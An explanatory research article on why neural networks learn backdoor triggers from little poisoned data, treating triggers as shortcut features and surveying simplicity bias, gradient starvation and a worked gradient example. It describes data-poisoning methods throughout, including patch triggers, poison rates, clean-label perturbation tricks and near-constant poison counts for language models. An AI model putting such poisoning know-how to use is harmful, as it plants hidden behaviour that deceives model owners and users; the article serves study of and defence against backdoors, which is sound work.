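# Why neural networks learn backdoor triggers easily: triggers as shortcut features

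## What backdoor triggers, shortcut features and simplicity bias are

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The usual way to plant one is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to a small part of the training data and the model learns the backdoor during normal training. Researchers have done this to image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models, often with very little poisoned data. Why so little is enough remains an open question, and Seddik and Seddik (2026) used it as their title: *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* One proposed answer, drawn from research on the mistakes that networks make without any attacker, is that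 a trigger is the kind of feature that training favors.

### A red square on 500 photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly among ten classes such as airplane, dog and horse. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) picked 500 training images at random, or 1 percent, and put a small red square on each. They labeled all 500 as class 0, which is "airplane" in the dataset's usual numbering, whatever the images showed. The other 49,500 images kept their correct labels. A network then trains on the altered dataset in the ordinary way. It guesses a class for each image, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the guess closer to the label.

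If the attack works, the trained network still classifies a photograph of a horse as "horse", but it classifies the same photograph as "airplane" when the red square is pasted onto it.

The square is the trigger, and "airplane" is the target label, the output the attacker ties to the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, here 1 percent. (Some studies instead count the share within a single class, so a poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing which share it measures.) Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of image triggers, uses the same two measures but reports clean accuracy as the loss relative to an unpoisoned model. It also describes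 the attacker's dilemma, which arises because a low poison rate is harder to notice but makes the backdoor harder to embed.

Khaddaj and colleagues report results for slightly higher poison rates on ResNet-9, a small image network. At a poison rate of 1.5 percent, one of their models correctly classified 86.64 percent of clean held-out images, but only 19.90 percent when every image carried the trigger. A model that gave the target label to every triggered image would still score 10 percent, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. At a poison rate of 5 percent, accuracy on triggered images fell to 12.92 percent, close to that 10 percent. A different attack of the same general type, also at 1.5 percent, left accuracy on triggered images at 49.57 percent, so a backdoor's success depends on more than the poison rate.

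These are all cases of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the triggered examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so a person inspecting the data finds airplanes labeled as airplanes. This attack is weaker. In the clean-label runs of Khaddaj and colleagues, models still classified 75.58 percent of triggered images correctly at a poison rate of 1.5 percent, and 41.89 percent at 5 percent. A plausible reason is competition from natural features, which are properties of an input that bear on its class, such as the shape of an animal or a wing. In a correctly labeled airplane image, the wing and the square both predict the label, so training can reduce the model's error without using the square. When a horse is labeled "airplane", the model has to use the square or memorize the image.

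### The first patch attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors triggered by a patch like the red square. They considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network or downloads a trained one. Their first experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST and two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. Both were placed in the bottom right corner of the image, which they had checked is always dark in the original images. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mislabel one digit as another. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09 percent of triggered digits.

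A second set of experiments used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. A yellow square made the network misclassify 90.3 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. The backdoor also worked when a Post-it note was stuck to a real stop sign near the researchers' office.

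Gu and colleagues then looked inside the networks and found that, in the digit classifier, some first-layer filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image) responded to the trigger and had no other apparent function. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. This may be because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so recognizing them took several layers.

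These results do not show that networks always learn backdoors easily. The attackers controlled the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change the step size or the batch size to get the training error to converge. Gu and colleagues singled out 10 percent as a low share of poisoned images in the training data, but later attacks needed far less.

### Cows, grass and shortcut features

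Networks also learn unintended cues from data that nobody has tampered with. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show that a commercial image-tagging service gave a picture of a cow on an alpine pasture the top label "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". Their main experiment used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier mislabeled 19.06 percent of images from familiar camera locations and 41.04 percent from new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14 and 19.56 percent. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the wider scenery cannot have been the only cause of the increase.

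In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data collected in the same way as the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network that relies on grass to identify cows can fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label "cow" in the training data but has no part in the task the designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove the opportunities for learning shortcuts.

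A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), formalizes this and includes triggers. Let F_input be the set of features available to the model, F_target the features it has to predict, and F_relevant the features in F_input that are relevant to the intended task. A function c assigns any two features a correlation between 0 and 1. The correlation c(f_i, f_j) is spurious if f_j belongs to F_target and f_i lies outside F_relevant. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between cows and pastures. Others come from how the data was collected, for instance if all the waterbird pictures are by one photographer who signs them. A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it.

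In this scheme, a trigger is an adversarial feature, f_adv, that the attacker adds to F_input. Adding it introduces a correlation, c(f_adv, f_target), that does not exist in the undistorted world. A poisoned dataset is therefore a biased sample, like the one with the signed waterbirds, except that the bias is deliberate.

The formalism fits rare triggers less well in one respect. The function c is symmetric, but a backdoor depends on how probable the label is given the feature, which is called the feature's predictivity. The survey names Pearson's coefficient as the most common way to compute c. In the red-square dataset, every image with a square is labeled "airplane", but only 500 of the roughly 5,450 images with that label have a square. Pearson's coefficient is therefore only about 0.29, even though the square's predictivity is 1. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens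 of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a text example. If an attacker inserts the meaningless word "mb" into favorable film reviews and labels them negative, the probability of "negative" given "mb" becomes very high.

### The simplicity account as three claims

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to fit simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports extreme cases in which networks used only the simplest feature. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each neuron) can shift this preference.

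Applied to backdoors, the idea yields three claims:

1. In the training data, the trigger predicts the target label perfectly.
2. The rule that detects the trigger is simple.
3. Training therefore acquires this rule quickly and from few examples.

Counting training examples is enough to check whether a trigger appears only with the attacker's chosen label. It always does if the attacker picks a pattern that never occurs in clean data, which is why the dark corner of the MNIST images was a convenient place for a trigger. An ordinary word may not meet this condition, because it can also appear in clean examples with other labels.

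The second claim needs a measure of simplicity, which is less well established. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field lacks a general and rigorous definition even of a feature. What counts as simple also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons, and it classified them by their position in the image. A convolutional network could not use that shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere. A feature's availability is how easily a given network can extract it, regardless of how predictive the feature is. One obvious influence on a trigger's availability is its strength, which is the size of the change it makes to the input, measured in a stated norm.

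Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the second claim in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They attached a two-layer side branch to an image network, running straight from the input to the final classifier, and trained both together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Early in training, under five attacks, the branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. A branch this shallow can express only fairly simple rules, so the rule it learned for detecting these triggers was evidently simple.

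*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference on how fast networks learn backdoors. Li and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of them the poisoned loss was almost zero after two passes through the data. Li and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is the easier task. But they infer this from the fast learning, so it can't also explain the fast learning, and the second claim needs separate evidence, such as the two-layer branch.

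Learning a trigger quickly is also different from learning it from few examples. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class, so it is unsurprising that a network fits them quickly. The same work has better evidence that few examples can be enough. Four of six attacks came close to a 100 percent success rate at a poison rate of 0.5 percent, and some succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. For language models, Seddik and Seddik cite a 2025 finding that the number of malicious documents needed stays nearly constant across models of very different sizes, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data.

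The rest of the argument could be true even if the trigger's simplicity is not what makes networks learn it easily. A proper test would vary only the trigger's complexity, holding fixed the poison rate and how well the trigger predicts the label.

### Who holds the view, and the alternatives

People who liken triggers to shortcuts do not all accept the whole account. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, remark in passing that backdoor attacks exploit spurious features. Li and colleagues refer to a "strong but task-irrelevant correlation", and *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023), on text classifiers, refers to "toxic shortcuts". Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs there naturally. Their example comes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where adding a tennis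 ball to other pictures makes a normally trained model more likely to predict "tennis ball", though nobody planted a trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar natural backdoors in models of program code, where certain tokens in clean but biased data act as triggers.

None of this requires a trigger to be simple. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the "strongest" feature in the dataset, but they define strength as how much the model's output changes with each added example, which they measured for the red square. This describes the feature's effect, not its complexity. Work by He and colleagues comes closer to the full account because it ties backdoors to simple text features and to models' tendency to settle on the simplest workable rule. Zhu and colleagues state the full account outright and name simplicity bias as the mechanism. According to *Bridging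 Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies had taken this approach of treating backdoor poisoning as a problem of spurious correlation.

Rival explanations focus on the network instead of the trigger. A network with more capacity than its task requires can learn the normal rule and also fit a few odd examples, or simply memorize them. Manoj and Blum call the formal measure of this excess capacity "memorization capacity", and its definition doesn't include how simple the trigger is.

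## Which features neural networks learn first

The idea that networks learn a trigger easily because it is simple rests mostly on experiments with no attacker. Researchers train a network on a dataset in which two or more features predict the label, then test it on data where one of those features no longer does, to see whether accuracy drops.

### Digits stacked on photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues define simplicity in a way that lets them control it. They count the straight pieces in the decision boundary, which is the line or surface where a classifier switches from one label to the other. A feature is simpler if a classifier using it alone needs fewer pieces to reach the best possible accuracy. For example, if positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, a single cut at zero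 separates them. If the two classes instead alternate along the axis in five bands, which Shah and colleagues call slabs, a classifier needs four cuts.

One synthetic dataset from Shah and colleagues has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. A single cut separates the classes along the first coordinate, while the classes alternate across five slabs along each of the other 49. After training, they scrambled coordinates by swapping in values from randomly picked examples. Scrambling the simple coordinate lowered the network's score for ranking positive examples above negative ones to 0.50, which is chance. Scrambling all 49 complex coordinates together left the score at a perfect 1.00. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100 percent accuracy on the same number of examples, so the complex coordinates were learnable.

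The image experiment has the same design. Each picture has an MNIST digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures classified them perfectly. When the researchers scrambled the digits, the networks' output scores no longer related to the class, but scrambling the photographs hardly changed the scores. Yet the photographs alone would have been nearly sufficient, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4 percent accuracy using only them.

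Shah and colleagues also tested a simple one-cut feature that predicted the label correctly for only 95 percent of examples, alongside seven-slab features that each did so for all of them. Fully connected networks reached only about 94 to 95 percent accuracy on test data, even after a search over four training settings, and scrambling the seven-slab features did not change this. The networks scored between 98 and almost 100 percent on the training data, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions to the one-cut feature without learning the seven-slab features that covered them. A network that only memorized poisoned images, which are also exceptions, would have no working backdoor.

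The photographs count as complex only by analogy, since nobody has counted the linear pieces needed to tell a car from a truck. Paren (2026) remarks in *Sometimes less is more* that the definition is hard to apply outside toy datasets. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that, when the initial weights are small, the neurons that matter line up in a few directions set by the data, however wide the network is and even if no straight line separates the classes. They also trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on stacked pictures with ten classes. At intervals they refitted its last layer on pictures whose digit no longer matched the photograph. Accuracy was poor, and the network relied more on digits toward the end of training, so training longer does not necessarily help it learn the complex feature.

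### Predictivity and availability

If a 95 percent feature can displace a 100 percent feature, predictivity alone does not determine which one a network uses. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the missing factor availability and vary it separately. Each of their examples starts from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature, the one that predicts the label better. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label. The network receives a vector of 100 values:

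x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and the amplification factors α_s and α_c set the size of each feature's contribution. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers makes it less available.

Because the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied on the amplified one more than the ideal classifier did. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was the less predictive feature, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the network's depth and was larger with nonlinear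 activation functions than with linear ones.

Their theory turns this into a short rule. It covers very wide two-layer networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a_1 μ_1 > a_2 μ_2

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. By this rule, the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. Linear networks show no such sensitivity to amplification. The proof uses a quadratic approximation, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so it establishes which feature has more influence but says little about how much more.

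In images, amplification is roughly the area a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each picture and let the color of each predict the label. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its color was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its color made the network better at recognizing birds on the wrong background. By this measure, a small patch should be less available than the scenery around it, so something other than area must make a patch trigger available.

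### Color before shape

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the features equally predictive. If every square in the training data is red and every ellipse is blue, color and shape predict the label equally well, and how the network classifies a red ellipse at test time shows which one it uses. They ran this test on a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of small patches), using drawings that varied in color, scale, shape and orientation.

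All three networks relied mainly on color. The fully connected network and the transformer used no other cue, while the ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed color as a possible cue, scale became the main one. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue dominated.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, so they looked for the smallest ResNet that could fit each set of labels with less than 1 percent error. Color took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation took more than 273,000, and none of their networks managed it. Earlier theory gives an upper bound on the probability that random weights produce a function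 f with complexity K(f):

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b), with a > 0

Weight settings that produce complex functions are exponentially rare, so training is more likely to end at a simple function. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that used a particular cue, disturbed their weights and trained them again. Networks that used color returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that used another cue shifted toward color.

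The bound only limits how common complex functions are, and results from four cues in one artificial dataset cannot establish a general rule. Still, the agreement across three very different architectures suggests that much of the order comes from the cues themselves.

### How one feature starves the others

The abundance of simple solutions makes it likely that training will end at one of them, but it does not explain why a network fails to pick up a second useful feature along the way. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) propose a mechanism in *Gradient Starvation*. It depends on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. If y is the label (+1 or −1) and ŷ is the network's output, an example's loss is log(1 + e^(−yŷ)). The example's contribution to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, contains the factor 1/(1 + e^(yŷ)). Starvation then proceeds as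 follows:

1. At the start ŷ is close to zero, so the factor is about 0.5 for every example, and every predictive feature receives a training signal.
2. The strongest feature grows fastest, and the examples that contain it soon get the right label.
3. As the network becomes more confident about these examples, yŷ rises and the factor shrinks. At yŷ = 5 it is about 0.007.
4. The same factor multiplies the signal for every other feature in those examples, so features that the network has not yet learned now receive almost nothing.

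Pezeshki and colleagues define this precisely for very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights. Feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength s_i of feature i lowers the trained network's response z_j* to feature j, that is, if dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0. They prove that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength.

Their simplest demonstration uses two curved clusters of points. When the clusters interlock, a network learns a curved boundary that depends on both axes. When the clusters are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network uses only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several common regularizers did not restore the curved boundary.

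A second experiment, with colored digits, is harder to interpret. In the training data, color matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of cases, and in the test data this relation was reversed. The network scored 23.7 percent on the test data, against 73.0 percent for a network trained on gray images. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no classifier could exceed 75 percent using the digit's shape. Color was therefore more predictive than shape as well as simpler. A penalty on large outputs provides better evidence for the mechanism, because it limits the network's confidence and so keeps the factor from vanishing. With this penalty, the network also learned the digit shapes and scored 68.4 percent, although the researchers had used the test data to tune the penalty.

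### Measuring the delay

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (*Complexity Matters*, 2024) measured how much one feature delays the learning of another. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some positions in the string and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a simpler function of other positions and agrees with the core feature with probability λ, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means they always agree. Some experiments use parities, which multiply d bits together, and others use staircases, which depend on the sign of x_1 + x_1x_2 + … + x_1x_2…x_d. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, but it gets almost no information about which bits a parity uses until it has found nearly all of them.

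Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a continuous supply of new examples. The networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or when λ, the strength of the spurious correlation, was higher. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The effect of λ was small up to a threshold and then rose sharply.

For parities, they also derived the size of the effect. If the network has learned the spurious feature and predicts from it with confidence λ, the starvation factor is 1 − λ for examples where the two features agree and λ for the exceptions, averaging 2λ(1 − λ). Without a spurious correlation, the average would be 0.5. The training signal for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size: 36 percent at λ = 0.9, 4 percent at λ = 0.99, and zero at λ = 1. This is consistent with the results on stacked pictures,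 where the digit and photograph always agreed and the networks never used the photograph.

At λ = 0.99, the networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but those of Shah and colleagues never learned the seven-slab features, even though the simple feature was wrong 5 percent of the time. The supply of new examples may explain the difference, because a network cannot memorize exceptions that appear only once in training.

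The neurons split into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious positions and one with large weights on the core positions. Almost all neurons that had learned the spurious feature stayed in the first group. When λ was high, the weights on the spurious feature remained large long after the core feature had emerged, but when λ was about 0.6, they shrank. Qiu and colleagues attribute the persistence to finite training. Predictions based on the core feature never reach complete confidence, so a second feature that is usually right still lowers the loss a little. Gu and colleagues found separate neurons for the sticker on traffic signs, which looks similar but may have a different cause.

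In the staircase experiments, the networks learned the simple and complex features at the same time, so networks do not always learn simple features first. Some methods for removing spurious correlations assume that they do, and those methods failed on this data.

### Dataset size, architecture and optimizer

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of feature also depends on the amount of data. The paper treats learning as compression, and measures a rule by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N examples. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but its better predictions save bits on every example, so its total falls below that of a simpler rule once N is large enough.

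They tested this on colored digits, each with a watermark in the last column of pixels. They used separately estimated costs to predict the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Networks ignored the watermarks until the dataset was large, because using them meant learning a collection of patterns. Larger collections delayed the switch. A patch trigger is a single fixed pattern, so on this view its rule should have a very low cost.

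Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, appear to have a strong simplicity bias. Paren compared them with fully connected networks on noisy parities, using noise to control predictivity and the number of bits to control availability. The transformers handled noise better but struggled with long parities, even when given a lot of data. The fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily as the data grew. These differences may not be due to architecture alone, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularization.

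*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers can learn some Boolean functions from noisy inputs but not others. It builds on evidence that transformers favor functions of low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when a single input bit flips. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites the possible explanation that sensitive functions correspond to sharp solutions that are hard to reach. For language models, *Position* (2026) cites findings that predictions early in training follow the frequencies of single words, and that a part of the network that handles word pairs also forms early.

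The bias toward simple features is avoidable. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines Muon, an optimizer that some developers use for large models. With ordinary gradient descent, a deep linear network learns one component of its task at a time, but a simplified version of Muon removes this ordering. It has a similar effect on linear attention, a simplified relative of the transformer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports that activation functions also affect the bias. Together, these results suggest a direct test of whether the bias makes backdoor triggers easy to learn. Researchers could train networks with and without it on the same poisoned data and compare the attack success rates.

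### What counts as simple

These studies measure simplicity in different ways. Each common measure conflicts with at least one result or with another measure, or has a built-in limitation.

| Measure | A feature is simple if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | its decision boundary needs few straight pieces | Amplifying a feature leaves the count unchanged, but Hermann and colleagues found that it changes which feature a network uses |
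| Linear separability | one straight boundary is enough | It puts five-slab and seven-slab features in the same category, but the networks of Shah and colleagues used only the five-slab feature |
| Boolean degree | it multiplies few bits together | A parity and a staircase can have the same degree, but Qiu and colleagues note that the parity is far harder to learn |
| Weight norm | small weights can separate the classes confidently | It favors using several features together, but trained networks often use one |
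| Volume in parameter space | many weight settings compute it | In the tests of Scimeca and colleagues it puts shape ahead of scale, but the ResNet relied more on scale |
| Description length | a network needs few examples to learn it | Marty and colleagues estimate it from learning itself, so it cannot independently explain why learning is fast |

The conflict over weight norm is the best documented. Among classifiers with weights of a given size, the one with the widest gap between the classes can be the most confident. With one linear and one three-slab coordinate, that classifier would use both equally. Shah and colleagues proved that, after brief training, a network with one hidden layer instead has larger weights on the linear coordinate than on the slab coordinate, by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. This is true even when the gap between the classes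 is much narrower in the linear coordinate.

Two newer papers propose ways to measure simplicity in ordinary trained networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticizes earlier measures for relying on carefully controlled datasets and proposes a frequency-based measure related to spectral bias. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits a polynomial to the trained network and uses the polynomial's effective degree as the measure. The effective degree predicted generalization better than widely used sharpness measures did, but it describes a whole network and does not rank the features within it.

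Paren expects the various measures to agree in most practical cases. They probably do for the simplest triggers. A bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark can be detected with one threshold on one input value, and it is linearly separable. Whether a faint overlay or a sentence structure counts as simple could depend on the measure, so calling such a trigger "simple" without naming the measure explains little.

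### Common features and rare triggers

A backdoor trigger appears in very few training examples, whereas the easy feature in most of these experiments appeared in all of them. Every stacked picture contained a digit, and every drawing had a color. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so nothing in training pushes it to learn chess. A trigger is like one of these arrows, but it appears on very few of the pages.

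Even the experiment closest to a patch attack used a common patch. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) put a 3×3 patch in the corner of 95 percent of the digits 0 to 4 and 5 percent of the digits 5 to 9, or about half of all training images. They split the network's output into components that training learns at different speeds, and the fastest ones relied mainly on the patch. In their analysis of linear networks, this speed depends on how common a feature is. In the simplest case, a group of examples has a speed advantage proportional to its share of the data times the squared length of its average input. A group with 1 percent of the data would then need an average input about seven times as long to match a group with half of the data.

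Gradient starvation also originally concerned frequency, as *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which the most frequent features hinder the learning of the least frequent ones. *Position* goes further and suggests that networks may favor patterns because they occur unusually often, not because they are simple, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature. The experiments with stacked pictures cannot rule this out. Although each picture had both a digit and a photograph, handwritten zeros look much more alike than cars do, so the pattern of a zero recurred more often than any pattern in the photographs.

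A trigger can distinguish between the two explanations because it is simple but rare. In the earlier dataset, 1 percent of the images have a red square. A rule that predicts "airplane" when the square is present and "not airplane" otherwise is right for 90.1 percent of the training images. Always predicting "not airplane" is right for 89.1 percent, so using the square improves accuracy by only one percentage point. Khaddaj and colleagues still got a working backdoor at a poison rate of 1.5 percent, so a preference for common patterns cannot be the whole explanation.

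## Why a trigger is learned although it is rare

At each step, training adds up the errors of the examples that contain a feature and adjusts the feature's weight by the total, regardless of how much accuracy the feature would add. A hundred examples with large errors can therefore change a weight as much as thousands with small ones. This is how a network can learn the red square even though using it adds only one percentage point to accuracy on the training data.

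### A dataset with 100 poisoned examples

Take 10,000 examples, half from a positive class and half from a negative one. An attacker adds a trigger to 100 negative examples and changes their labels to positive. The model has two inputs. The natural feature n is +1 for a true positive and −1 for a true negative, whatever the label, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The output is

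f = wn + vt

where both weights start at zero and a positive f means a positive prediction. With the logistic loss, each example has an error e = 1/(1 + e^(yf)), where y is the label (+1 or −1). This is the factor behind gradient starvation, which shrinks from 0.5 as the model becomes confident of the given label. It rises toward 1 if the model becomes confident of the other label. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to a sum over all examples:

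push on w = Σ e·y·n

push on v = Σ e·y·t

The 9,900 clean examples have t = 0, so they add nothing to the second sum, however large their errors are. The 100 poisoned examples all have y = 1 and t = 1, so they all push v upward.

At the start, the clean examples push w up by 4,950 and the poisoned ones push it down by 50, while v receives a push of only 50. As w grows, the errors on the clean examples shrink, but the errors on the poisoned ones grow because their natural feature points to their original class. The last column of the table shows the result if the attacker instead puts the trigger on 100 truly positive examples and leaves their labels unchanged.

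| Natural weight w | Trigger weight v | Push on w | Push on v | Push on v with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,900 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 375 | 94 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 82 | 96 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 14 | 52 | less than 1 |

By the time w reaches 4, training increases the trigger weight v faster than w, although the trigger appears in only 1 percent of the data. A true negative with the trigger gets the target label once v exceeds w, which happens when both are about 5. Logistic classifiers trained on photographs of airplanes and frogs also learn backdoors, and *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that more flexible classifiers learn them more easily. In the example, a strict limit on the size of the weights would keep v from growing large enough to change the label.

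Adding more clean examples would not reduce the total push on v. Over a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of poisoned examples therefore matters more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports near-constant poison counts for language models, which agrees with this.

A large network could also memorize the 100 examples one by one, but it would need a separate weight for a unique detail of each example, and only that example's error would update the weight. All 100 errors update the trigger weight, so it grows 100 times as fast if the trigger and the unique details are equally large. A faint trigger loses this advantage because a feature's size multiplies both the gradient of its weight and the weight's effect on the output. A unique detail ten times as large as the trigger would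 therefore change its own example's output as quickly as the trigger does.

The example explains why a model learns the trigger at all, but not why it would learn it early. In the example, v overtakes w only after about 25 times as many steps as w needs to reach 3. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, however, networks learned poisoned images faster than clean ones. One likely reason is that the natural feature in the example is a single ready-made number, while a real network has to build a detector for horses out of pixels. The poison rate was also ten times higher in those experiments than in the example. But *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, found that with the BadNets patch attack, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually worked well.

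The same benchmark measured gradients in real networks and found that poisoned images had much larger gradients than clean ones at every poison rate tested, especially early in training. But at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, their combined effect was still too weak to dominate the updates. This fits the example, in which the poisoned examples start with a small share of the total gradient and gain influence only as the errors on clean examples shrink.

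### When the labels are correct

In the clean-label version of the example, the triggered examples never have larger errors than the others, so v cannot exceed a hundredth of w. The trigger still predicts the label perfectly, but there is almost no error left for the trigger to correct.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small patch in the corner. When they also changed the labels of the patched images, 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 percent of the training set, were enough to create a very effective backdoor. When they put the patch only on correctly labeled images, the attack mostly failed. Even with the patch on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten target classes.

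Two methods made the natural features harder to use while keeping the labels believable to a person. One used a generative model to shift each image slightly toward another class. The other made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained network. With the second method, 75 correctly labeled images gave an attack success rate above 50 percent for half of the classes. Larger changes made both methods more effective.

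Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 images of automobiles and tracked the network's loss on them during training, both with and without the patch. With the patch, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying heavily on the patch to classify these images.

Harder images do not always help the attacker. In an experiment with random noise, a little noise on the poisoned images raised the attack success rate, but a lot of noise lowered it. Turner and colleagues suggest that when an image has no recognizable content, the network learns to use the patch only when there are no other features to use. In the worked example, this corresponds to setting n = 0 for the poisoned examples. Any positive v then gives them the right label, and their errors shrink without v having to exceed w. At test time,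 however, the trigger has to outweigh the features of a clear picture of a horse. The network learns this best from training images whose natural features point to another class, as they do when an attacker changes the labels.

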